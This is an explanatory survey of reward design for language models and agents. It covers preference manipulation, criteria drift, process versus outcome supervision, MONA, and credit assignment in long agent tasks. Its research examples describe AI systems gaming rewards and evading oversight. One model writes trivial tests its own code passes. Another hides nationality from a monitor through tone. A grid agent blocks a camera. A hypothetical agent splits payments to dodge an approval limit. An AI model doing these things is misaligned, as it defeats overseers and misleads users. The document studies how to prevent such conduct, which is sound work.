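| Bob as he was at the start | 5 × (−100) = −500 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Bob as he is at the end | 5 × 100 = 500 | 0 | Show them |
| Only what every version of Bob accepts | Fails, because the earlier Bob objects | Passes | Do nothing |

The first row resembles a recommendation system that maximizes clicks over time, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. If the system acts H times, showing conspiracies yields a total reward of 100 × (H − 2), so changing Bob becomes worthwhile once H reaches 3. The researchers prove a more general version for simple cases in which a person can change only once. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, causing the change is the best plan over a long enough period, however much reward is lost at first.

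A shorter period would protect Bob, but it would encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait earns a click immediately and erodes the user's trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will choose it. Judging an assistant over a longer period takes that lost trust into account, which can remove the incentive to use clickbait but create another harmful incentive.

### The earlier self, the later self, or both

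People often refine their judgments over time, which is a good reason to trust the later self. But a rule that requires only the later self's approval lets a system use any method that gets the person to approve. The paper likens ordinary RLHF to this rule, because labelers judge a reply after reading it and the reply may have swayed them. Asking weeks later gives the system more time to influence the answer. Hindsight simulation avoids much of this problem in the shopping task, where the shopper learns new facts but the requirement stays fixed.

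Judging by the earlier self protects Bob only because he starts out not wanting conspiracy theories. If he starts as a believer, then under the same rule, the system should keep showing them to him and try to win him back if he loses interest. The paper calls this lock-in. Similarly, a therapy chatbot could keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that its user initially endorses, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

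People can also ask for a change that they later hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant serving this ambition encourages him to become one. He then finds that he dislikes the life, but the assistant keeps pushing him to pursue it because it still follows his earlier preference.

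The most cautious rule requires agreement. A plan passes if every version of the person that could come about rates it at least as highly as having no system at all:

expected reward of the plan, judged under θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing, judged under θ, for every θ

Among the plans that pass, the system chooses one that it can't improve for one version of a person without making it worse for another. It may still influence people, but only in ways that leave no version of them worse off by that version's own standards. An agent that saves a traveler hours of comparing flights would probably pass, but one that gradually persuades the traveler to stop checking its purchases would fail if the traveler's earlier self objected strongly enough.

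The drawback is that doing nothing may be the only plan that passes, as in Bob's case. It can also be hard to define "doing nothing" for a system that people already use every day. The researchers compare eight rules and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that the system knows every version of a person's preferences. They prove that each rule can fail but don't address how often it would.

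A developer could apply a milder form of the agreement rule by training only on conversations that users approve of both immediately and later. This would exclude the messages people regretted sending, but not the conspiracy theories they still believed. It would also discard a lot of data, since many users never give a second rating.

### Criteria that change during grading

Standards can also change when nobody is trying to influence them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps people write criteria for grading a language model's outputs and turns those criteria into automatic checks, written as code or as instructions to another model. The researchers noticed a circular problem they call criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria.

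Suppose someone grading logs from an AI travel agent starts with two criteria, a correct itinerary and a total within budget. The first four logs pass. In the fifth, the agent buys a non-refundable ticket without asking, and the grader realizes that getting the user's approval matters too. The grader fails that run, but one of the first four may have included the same kind of purchase. If so, a reward model trained on all five grades would learn from inconsistent labels, even though the grader had become more careful.

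Regrading the earlier logs may not be enough, because Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira found that some criteria seem to depend on the particular outputs people have seen. A different set of logs might have led to different criteria. This is a problem for rubrics that developers write in advance and use throughout training, because as the model improves, it will produce kinds of output the developers had not seen when they wrote the rubric. People checking agents' work may also revise what they count as correct as they go.

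Criteria drift makes a gap between early and late ratings harder to interpret. A user who rates a conversation lower after a month may have seen bad consequences, or may have used a better assistant and learned to expect more. Ji and Chen's remedy of comparing only scores given within seconds of each other can't help here, because the early and late ratings have to be far apart in time.

### When a change of mind is learning

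A rule that treats every change in a person's standards as a threat would also prevent education. The grader who started to care about approval had learned something. Bob's numbers could equally describe a reluctant music student who hates the first lesson (−100) and loves all the later ones (+100), so a rule that protects Bob from conspiracy theories would also deny the student those lessons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* acknowledges that the same mathematics can describe welcome influence. Such influence may be the main reason to use educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

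Some apparent changes in what people want may leave their values unchanged. Someone who asks for breakfast and then declines a second one still has the same tastes. A traveler who stops objecting to a ticket on learning that it is refundable has gained a fact, and their values may be the same as before. According to the paper, neither case should generally count as a change in the reward function. But current methods learn from people's choices, which reflect beliefs, moods and values together. Separating these would require a model of what the person believed, while relying instead on what they would choose if their beliefs were accurate would require someone to know which beliefs are accurate.

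How the change came about is another clue to whether the person learned something. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. Confidence that depends on not hearing the other side probably doesn't come from learning. A developer could test for this by presenting the missing viewpoint and asking again. The test works less well for a taste in music or Derek's dislike of poetry, which come more from experience than from information.

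The critical replies in those experiments changed people's minds too. In the imagined disputes, that change seems like a correction, because many outsiders had judged the person to be at fault. Users' private decisions about work or relationships seldom come with such a judgment. Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their own values, and that even a well-meaning chatbot risks disempowering users if it substitutes its judgment for theirs. On that view, talking users into better values could also harm them.

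Asking people why their rating changed would help to separate these cases. If the traveler now approves of the purchase because the ticket proved refundable, a developer can check the airline's terms. If the traveler no longer minds purchases made without approval, the developer can check whether the agent's earlier purchases were sound and whether it reported their costs honestly. A year of good purchases would be a reason to trust the agent more, but the traveler could feel just as satisfied, without good reason, if a year of polished reports had left out the lost fares.

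## Grading the steps or grading the result

Grading an agent's individual steps can catch what its polished reports leave out. Most research on this approach is in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and a person can check each line of working.

### Correct steps and promising steps

Outcome supervision trains a model on a judgment of the final result only, while process supervision trains it on judgments of the individual steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, express the difference in terms of the data. For a run of n steps, the two kinds of data are

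process data: s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …, sₙ, aₙ, rₙ

outcome data: s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, sₙ, aₙ, R, where R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Process data and outcome data both list every situation s and action a. Process data also give a reward r for each step, whereas outcome data give only the total. A process reward model is trained to score steps, and an outcome reward model is trained to score results.

However, a good score for a step can mean either that the step is right, given the problem and the steps before it (a correctness label), or that the run is likely to succeed from that point on (a promise label).

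Grading the steps and grading the result can lead to different judgments even on an easy problem. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about a man who changes his face mask twice every time he goes out. He goes out three times a day, so he uses 12 masks in two days. Suppose a model continues the solution ten times from each of the steps below. The last step comes from a real model's answer, but the counts are invented.

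| Latest step | Correct? | Continuations that reach 12 |
|---|---|---|
| He uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | Yes | 9 of 10 |
| Two days contain 48 hours | Yes | 4 of 10 |
| There are 2 days in a day, so 6 × 2 = 12 | No | 10 of 10 |

The remark about hours is true, but it makes the model more likely to multiply by 48. The last step makes no sense, though it happens to produce the right number.

A labeler can decide a correctness label by reading the solution so far, and nothing that happens later can change it. A promise label is a forecast, so it depends on the model as well as the step. A stronger model would ignore the hours and reach 12 every time, so the same sentence would have higher promise.

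Labeling instructions often mix correctness and promise. Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark the first major mistake, either a false statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the solution. *VersaPRM* (2025) stays closer to correctness, accepting a logical step even if its direction later proves wrong. *AutoPSV* (2024) bases its labels on promise. It trains a scorer on final answers, uses its score for a partial solution to estimate the chance of success, and labels a step as an error if that estimate falls far enough.

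### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task, using grade-school word problems. They counted wrong final answers and had people check how often the reasoning behind right answers contained a wrong step.

In the approach closest to pure outcome supervision, the model wrote many solutions and trained on those that reached the right answer. In the most process-based approach, the model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. Each model then wrote 96 solutions per problem and chose one, either by majority vote or with the help of a reward model.

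| What the model trained on | How it chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

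Training on final answers produced almost as many right answers and needed only a few tokens of human input per problem instead of hundreds. But more of those right answers came from faulty reasoning. The last column is imprecise because the people checking the steps often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both checkers saw it, and 31.7% if it counted when either did.

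The outcome reward model was surprisingly good at catching faulty reasoning. It was trained only on whether final answers were right, but its scores for partial solutions matched people's correctness labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than computing the final answer internally. Training the answers-only model against this reward model, instead of directly against the answers, cut its reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%.

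They warn that this may not carry over to other tasks. In mathematics, a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so a model that learns to predict right answers also learns a lot about right steps. Manipulating a user, by contrast, can raise the user's reported satisfaction. An outcome reward model for a chatbot could therefore learn to favor manipulation.

### 800,000 step labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more labels. Uesato and colleagues had labeled 1,560 solutions, while the OpenAI team collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of the problems came from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics.

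Labelers marked a step as positive if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and if it moved the solution forward. A step that met every condition except the last was neutral, and anything else was negative. An early version of the task showed why progress needs its own condition. Labelers chose among several possible next steps, and the solution continued from one they had approved. Some solutions got stuck in long series of neutral steps that made hardly any progress.

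The team fine-tuned reward models from GPT-4 and tested them on 500 held-out problems. For each problem, another model wrote 1,860 solutions and each reward model picked one.

| Method of choosing | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% |

The process reward model scored a complete solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. A solution with one step at 10% therefore can't score above 10%, however good the other steps are. The rule also penalizes length. If every step has a probability of 95%, a ten-step solution scores 60% and a twenty-step solution scores 36%.

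The comparison in the table isn't entirely fair, because the two reward models trained on different solutions. People labeled the solutions for the process reward model, mostly wrong ones that an earlier process reward model had scored highly, while the outcome reward model trained on a random set about ten times as large. Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model supplied the labels instead of people. They trained small reward models on identical solutions, labeled by whether each step was correct, whether the whole solution was sound, or whether the final answer was right. Step labels worked best at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels worked better than final-answer labels, presumably because checking only the final answer rewards solutions that reach it by faulty reasoning.

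The team thinks step labels work better because they make credit assignment easier. Labelers stopped at the first mistake, so both methods gave the same information about a correct solution. For a wrong solution, an outcome label shows only that there is a mistake, while step labels also show where the first one is. Most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake, so learning that another one is wrong adds little information. The team also thinks the amount of data explains why Uesato and colleagues found similar results for both methods. In the team's experiments, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

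These experiments tested how well reward models choose among finished solutions. The team deliberately did not use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the results don't show how reliable step scores remain when a model learns to maximize them. The labelers also had help that someone judging an agent often lacks. Labelers at OpenAI could see the correct final answer, and those at DeepMind a complete reference solution.

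### Estimating promise by running continuations

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers looked for a way to produce them automatically. *PRO-Step* (2026) names two 2024 projects, Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, that scaled up training this way. The basic method, like CollabLLM, runs several continuations from the same point, but it just counts how many reach the known answer.

The resulting promise label has several sources of error, one of which is chance. Suppose a developer runs eight continuations from a step and labels the step good if any of them succeeds. If each continuation has a 20% chance of success, all eight will fail about 17% of the time, and the step will get a bad label. The other 83% of the time it will get a good label, even if it contains a mistake that the model only occasionally recovers from.

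More continuations would reduce that error, but they would still measure a step's promise rather than its correctness. They would only confirm that the nonsense about "2 days in a day" reliably leads to 12. A sound step can also get a bad label because the model continuing it is too weak to finish. A continuation counts as successful if it passes whatever check comes at the end of the run. If continuations of the conference trip end with the agent's report, the non-refundable ticket may look promising every time.

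Jia and colleagues identify another error, which can occur even if the promise estimates are perfect. Suppose a model can try to solve a problem by a familiar method or an elegant one. The familiar method succeeds 90% of the time. The elegant method has two possible second steps, one that always leads to success and one that always leads to failure. The model currently chooses both the method and the second step at random, so its chance of success at the start is 70%.

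| Route | Promise after each step | Sum of promises | Change at each step | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.2, 0 | 0.2 |
| Elegant method with the right second step | 0.5, 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.2, +0.5 | 0.3 |

A developer who rewards each step according to the chance of success at that point will train the model to use the familiar method, because that method keeps the model in a promising position for longer. Rewarding the change in that chance favors the elegant method, which always works. The changes add up to the final chance of success minus the chance at the start, so a detour through promising positions adds no reward.

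The change in promise is an advantage that compares a step with what the current model would usually do, whereas the advantage in the regret account compares it with the best possible action. Jia and colleagues prove that when this change is used as the reward, the best behavior is also best under the true reward, whichever model supplies the comparison. They also prove that rewarding promise itself can leave a model at least a third short of the highest possible reward.

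### When outcomes contain enough information

The same paper challenges the idea that learning from outcomes is inherently much harder than learning from step-by-step grades. Its method finds step rewards whose sums match the observed totals, then trains on them as if someone had labeled the steps.

Suppose a traveler gives 7 points to a trip with a direct flight and a central hotel, 5 to one with a direct flight and a distant hotel, and 4 to one with a connecting flight and a central hotel. If the points add up, the central hotel is worth 2 more than the distant one, and the direct flight is worth 3 more than the connecting one. A trip with a connecting flight and a distant hotel should therefore get 2 points, even though nobody has rated it.

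This works only if the data contain enough examples of every step the trained agent is likely to take, though the steps don't have to appear in the same sequence. The coverage condition limits C, the largest ratio of how often the agent takes an action in a situation to how often that action appears in that situation in the data.

The difference can be very large. Suppose the data come from an agent that made 20 two-way choices at random, and the new agent always takes the first option. Each of its choices appears in half the runs, so C is 2, but its exact sequence appears in only one in 2²⁰ runs, or about one in a million. Many researchers had assumed that any guarantee for outcome supervision would require the data to cover whole sequences, which would make it useless here.

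With N runs of n steps each, the error in predicting an agent's average total reward is at most proportional to

n^(3/2) × √(C / N)

apart from a factor that depends on how many reward functions the developer considers and how certain the guarantee must be. Errors in the estimated step rewards could in principle hide by canceling out, with one step scored too high and a later one too low. But different runs pass through the same situation by different routes. If the errors cancel in some runs and not in others, the totals reveal them, and if they always cancel, they do no harm.

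"Not much harder" here means that the difficulty doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the run. It can still grow quickly, since keeping the guarantee equally strong for runs ten times as long takes a thousand times as many runs. Jia and colleagues extend the result to Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole runs, but that adds a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible scores and is about 22,000 for a range of 5 points.

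The result also leaves out the most important case for language models, where the situation usually includes all the text so far. In the example with 20 choices, C is only 2 because the situation doesn't include earlier choices. If it did, the situation before the last choice would be extremely rare, and C would rise to about a million. The paper acknowledges that the condition then becomes about as demanding as covering whole sequences. Leaving out the history can make the condition easier to meet, but it can also make the reward model wrong, as when a hotel is useless without a flight.

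The theorem covers only data that a developer has already collected, not training in which the agent keeps generating new runs. It also assumes that the totals reflect the true rewards, though it allows for chance errors in comparisons. That assumption fails when a solution reaches 12 through nonsensical steps, or when a traveler hasn't yet discovered that the ticket is non-refundable. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of process supervision probably comes from limitations of current algorithms. Their theorem makes that plausible where its conditions hold, but Lightman and colleagues' experiments used language models, for which the coverage condition is hard to meet.

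### Process reward models after DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned to reason mainly from rewards for right answers and correct formatting, which a program could check. The company's technical report lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because models label steps unreliably and people can't label enough of them. Finally, a learned reward model is vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds unintended ways to score well. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes resources and complicates training.

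DeepSeek accepted that reward models that grade each step can help rank finished answers or guide a search, but found that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning didn't justify the extra computation. This doesn't contradict Lightman and colleagues' results, since they used their reward models only to rank finished answers.

Later work repeats some of DeepSeek's concerns. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly against a process reward model can exploit the reward model's flaws without reasoning any better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing process reward models usually fail on mathematics harder than their training problems, and do worse than language models simply told to criticize each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that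 checks whether each step produces the right type of output. This check is harder to fool, but someone has to specify what it looks for.

Researchers still use step scores. PRO-Step trains a model to explain its judgment before scoring each step of a search for information, and *BioPRM* (2026) checks the steps of biological laboratory protocols. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found a general move toward step-level signals, because a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer. They also warn that if developers train and evaluate agents with step signals that share assumptions about progress, the evaluation may miss errors those assumptions cause.

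As of late 2026, outcome rewards work well where a program can check the answer, and most of the interest in step rewards concerns tasks where it can't or where the run is very long. But step labels are harder to produce for agents. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can't repeatedly rerun an agent from the middle of a task if the agent has already sent an email or deleted a file.

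### Approval in advance

Some researchers prefer process supervision for safety reasons, whether or not it improves performance. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organization Ought made this case, and Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that advises on business decisions. Under outcome supervision, the adviser learns to recommend whatever looks good in hindsight, such as product launches that turned out profitable. Under process supervision, it learns to recommend what looks good in advance to a person who has examined the decision carefully with the help of AI tools.

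One argument for process supervision is that it can work for long-range forecasts and policy decisions whose results won't arrive in time to train on. Another is that systems can become good at gaming measures of success. If people reward only steps they understand and approve of, a system has less incentive to look for high-scoring strategies that nobody would accept.

Uesato and colleagues argue that process supervision can also remove the incentive to change a user's preferences, which was the problem in Bob's case. An assistant that is rewarded for each action's own rating, and not for the action's effect on later ratings, gains nothing by making the user easier to please. Lightman and colleagues add that safer training methods often reduce performance, but process supervision improved it in their experiments. They acknowledge that nobody knows how far this result holds outside mathematics.

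When people grade a model's steps, the steps they approve may not be the ones that produced the answer. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) notes that a developer can't verify that a model's written reasoning was necessary for its conclusion. This doubt applies less to an agent's purchases and messages, since they are the behavior that matters.

The main objection to grading steps is that approved steps may still add up to a bad plan. Suppose an AI travel agent needs approval for any purchase over $400, and it avoids asking by splitting the payment for a $900 upgrade into three installments of $300. A labeler who sees each payment separately may approve all three, although the traveler would have refused the total. Showing labelers the earlier steps would expose this trick, but a capable agent might find bad plans that nobody would recognize as bad even with the full log.

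Ordinary reinforcement learning makes this worse because it rewards an action partly for the approval that later actions receive. An agent can then learn to take an acceptable-looking step because it makes a high score easier to get later.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove that incentive. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. *Thoughts on process based supervision* traces the underlying idea back through Ought and Holden Karnofsky to Paul Christiano. The method changes what each action earns:

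ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected rewards later

MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful. In Knox and colleagues' interpretation of chat training, the labeler's choice similarly takes later turns into account, but MONA makes this an explicit part of the overseer's job.

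Researchers at Google DeepMind tested MONA on three tasks. In each, they gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards, so the only difference was whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions.

In the first task, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and the code that follows earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1.0 on trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favors trivial tests by 1.9 to 1.5. MONA rewards the tests only for their own grade, so both kinds earn 0.9 and the model has no incentive to write trivial ones. In the experiment, ordinary training produced simple tests and poor code that passed them. MONA's models had lower scores during training but wrote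 code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The second task was to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten version. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern. When the researchers swapped the nationality labels, its performance fell sharply. The swap did not affect the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

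The third was a small grid game in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent could score twice by first blocking the camera with the other box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reanalyzed the published data from one version of the game. In that data, 91.5% of runs with ordinary training ended in this kind of cheating, compared with none under MONA. The cheating returned when Farquhar and colleagues let MONA's agent optimize over more steps.

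The tasks show that the method can work when a bad plan requires several steps. But the researchers designed the tasks to provoke such plans, and the two that used language models had only two steps each.

### What foresight costs

Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that depends on results. In the loan task, they scored the rewritten application by the outcome a fixed copy of a model reached from it, instead of by the overseer's judgment. The cheating came back because the model learned to write in a tone that influenced the copy's decision. Many automatic step labels also depend on the outcome a model reaches when it continues from a step, so using them as approval would undo MONA's protection.

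This puts MONA at odds with training on hindsight ratings. Liang and colleagues showed raters simulated outcomes so that a chatbot couldn't profit from false promises. Farquhar and colleagues reply that outcomes can bring back multi-step plans that the rater doesn't recognize as harmful. The two methods address different problems. A false claim about a television is a single bad action, which MONA doesn't prevent if the overseer believes the claim. In the programming task, MONA also wouldn't stop a model from writing code that just lists the expected answers, because that takes only one step.

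MONA's drawback is that the agent can't learn from successes the overseer fails to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts at first took the move for a blunder, so an overseer would probably have rejected it. An overseer with perfect foresight would remove this drawback, and the researchers prove that if approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the trained agent will do at least as well as the expert. In practice, though, they expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary training, and they don't recommend it for current systems, whose misbehavior people can still usually detect and correct.

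Heath's results suggest that much may depend on the overseer. With perfect approval, agents in the published data did the intended task 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced this with approval from a learned model, the best agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. But that agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so too little training may explain much of the shortfall.

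A developer using MONA should also make each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and that it can't cause serious harm by itself. For the conference trip, buying a ticket could be one step. An overseer who knows that plans change could refuse to approve a non-refundable fare. But if this organizer moves its conferences every year and the overseer doesn't know it, the agent would never learn from the lost fares. An agent trained on outcomes could learn to avoid those tickets, even if nobody understood why.

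## Assigning credit within long agent tasks

Lightman and colleagues paid people to label steps in mathematical solutions, but an agent may take hundreds of steps, too many to label in most projects. Developers therefore often give each finished run a single score. The training algorithm must then determine which steps helped or hurt the result, a problem called credit assignment.

### One score for a hundred steps

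Suppose an agent needs a hundred steps to move a company's customer records to a new system. At step 3 it notices that the two systems write dates differently and plans a conversion. At step 17 it deletes the old records without checking that the copy is complete, and some of the data is lost for good. The other 98 steps are competent, but the run fails and scores 0.

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the scores:

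credit for a run = (its score − the group's average score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of eight runs succeed, each success gets +1.62 and each failure gets −0.54. As *AgentOPSD* (2026) points out, standard GRPO gives every turn in a run the same credit. Step 3 and step 17 of this failed run both get −0.54, so training on it makes the agent slightly less likely to notice the date problem next time. If all eight runs fail, every step gets 0 and the agent learns nothing from them.

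Over many runs these errors average out, because good steps appear more often in successful runs, but this is slow. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time when it notices the date problem and 40% of the time when it doesn't. A developer would need about 100 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference made by this one step.

### Actions that change the world

In mathematics, adding a line to a solution has a known effect, so a program can try many continuations from the same point and keep the best. Choudhury (2025) notes in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* that this kind of search is impractical for agents because they act on websites, files and other systems whose responses they can't predict.

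Some actions also can't be undone. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that agents trained on final results struggled with such irreversible mistakes.

Agent steps are also harder to judge by reading than steps in a math solution. A reader can check a line of algebra against the lines above it, but whether the deletion at step 17 was a mistake depends on the state of the copy, which may not be in the log. The value of step 3 becomes clear only much later, when the agent converts the dates correctly.

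### Averaging over repeated runs

Choudhury's method, AgentPRM, estimates the value of each step from how often runs that include it succeed. It has three stages:

1. The agent attempts each task many times from the beginning. For every action, a program averages the final scores of all the runs that took that action after the same history.
2. A reward model learns to predict these averages.
3. The agent trains to choose actions that the reward model scores highly, without drifting too far from its previous version.

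The cycle then repeats, because the old averages describe what the old agent would have done. If ten runs open a cabinet after the same history and seven succeed, that action has a value of 0.7, apart from any discounting. This value is a promise label, but the program can get it without restarting a run from the middle.

Choudhury tested AgentPRM on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A small language model completed 64.9% of unfamiliar tasks before AgentPRM training and 88.1% after three cycles of it. GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, completed 65.7%. Choudhury didn't test the same small model trained only on final scores, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from valuing individual steps.

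The agent also learned to exploit the reward model. In one experiment with a reward model trained on 10,000 runs, the score for individual steps kept rising while the success rate fell from 82% to 70%. Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping that disagreement among them would reveal the problem, but all their scores rose.

The averages are also useful only if several runs pass through the same situation. Liu and colleagues object that this rarely happens in open-ended language tasks, because two runs seldom produce the same text.

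### Judging an action by what happens next

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, don't need repeated situations. A model judge reads each action together with what immediately followed, such as an error message, a test result or a user's reply. It votes +1, 0 or −1, and the system asks for m separate votes. The reward for a step is

o + (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

where o is the score for the whole run and each r is a vote. Suppose o is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the judge votes three times. A step with votes of +1, +1 and −1 in a successful run gets 1 + 1/3 = 1.33. A step with three votes of −1 in the same run gets 0, and a step with three votes of +1 in a failed run gets 1. Good work in a failed run can therefore earn more than bad work in a successful one.

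Training then compares steps with the same number in different runs of a task. This is simple, but one agent may be reading instructions at step 12 while another is already submitting its work. Wang and colleagues report that the comparison works in practice.

They compared this combined reward with the final score alone in two settings. The combined reward raised accuracy from 19% to 25% for an agent that used tools to solve competition mathematics problems. It raised the success rate from 31% to 33% for an agent that operated a computer through its screen, measured on tasks from that agent's training set. The second gain is small, and running the judge takes extra computing power.

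The method works best when a mistake has a visible effect right away. But after step 17, the computer might only confirm that the files were deleted, which looks like success to a judge with no information about the incomplete copy.

### Rerunning the final checks after every turn

Many agent tasks end with a set of automatic checks. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, run these checks after every turn of training, so that progress comes from the state of the environment and not from a model's estimate. Progress is the fraction of checks that pass, and each turn earns a reward for changing it:

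reward for a turn = 0.5 × (progress after the turn − progress before it)

In their example, an agent has to move a wake-up alarm to 6:00 and turn off two others, labeled Gym and Work. One attempt reads the list of alarms and declares the task done. Another moves the wake-up alarm and turns off Gym but leaves Work on. Both fail, so standard GRPO treats them the same.

ProCredit gives each turn a credit with two parts. One compares the whole run with other attempts at the task, counting both the final result and progress. The other adds up everything the run earns from that turn onward and subtracts the average for all turns in the group. With a third attempt that succeeds, the turns of the half-finished attempt get these credits:

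| Turn | Checks passed | Reward for the turn | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the list of alarms | 0 of 3 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Move the wake-up alarm | 1 of 3 | 0.17 | −0.69 |
| Turn off Gym | 2 of 3 | 0.17 | −0.85 |
| Declare the task done | 2 of 3 | 0 | −1.02 |

Both turns of the attempt that changed nothing get −1.44, while the turns of the successful attempt get between 1.46 and 1.96. In the half-finished attempt, the turn where the agent declared the task done too early gets the lowest value, which seems right.

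Reading the list passes no checks, but it gets as much credit as moving the alarm because its credit includes the progress that follows. This makes sense if the agent needed the list, but a pointless lookup at the same moment would get the same credit.

The main test used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps in which agents carry out tasks for a user. Ma and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 90 tasks. The table gives the percentage of 168 new tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

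| Model size (billions of parameters) | GRPO | Best method using only final results | Progress added to the run's score | ProCredit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.3 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 71.5 |
| 9 | 72.8 | 77.0 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
| 35 | 75.0 | 78.5 | 76.4 | 78.7 |

The last two columns are the most informative comparison because both methods use the same information about progress. The method that credits progress to the turns where it occurred did better at every model size. Its advantage over the best method that uses only final results almost disappears for the largest model. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because larger models fail less often, which leaves less for progress scores to add. ProCredit also beat GRPO by 2 to 4 points in a second environment, but that difference is less than one of the 21 test tasks.

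Discounting later rewards hurt performance considerably. With a discount factor of 0.95, each extra turn reduces the credit that earlier turns get for later success by 5%, so the agent learns to take fewer turns. On hard tasks, the middle-sized model's average run fell from 31 turns to 24, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%.

### When extra rewards are safe

Rewarding steps can also teach an agent to do busywork. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for finishing the alarm task and 0.1 each time a check starts to pass. An agent that finishes in five turns earns 1.3, while one that spends fifty turns switching Gym off and on earns 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 and never finishes. Similarly, researchers in the 1990s rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving toward a goal, and it learned to ride in circles.

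The developer can prevent this by deducting 0.1 whenever a check stops passing. Switching Gym off and on then earns nothing. This is an example of potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, analyzed. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward for moving to the next state s′:

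extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, the extra rewards in a run add up to the final potential minus the initial one, so an agent that returns to its starting state earns no net bonus. If all runs start in the same state and the final potential is always zero, every run gets the same total bonus, so the bonus can't change which behavior is best, even if the developer chose the potentials badly.

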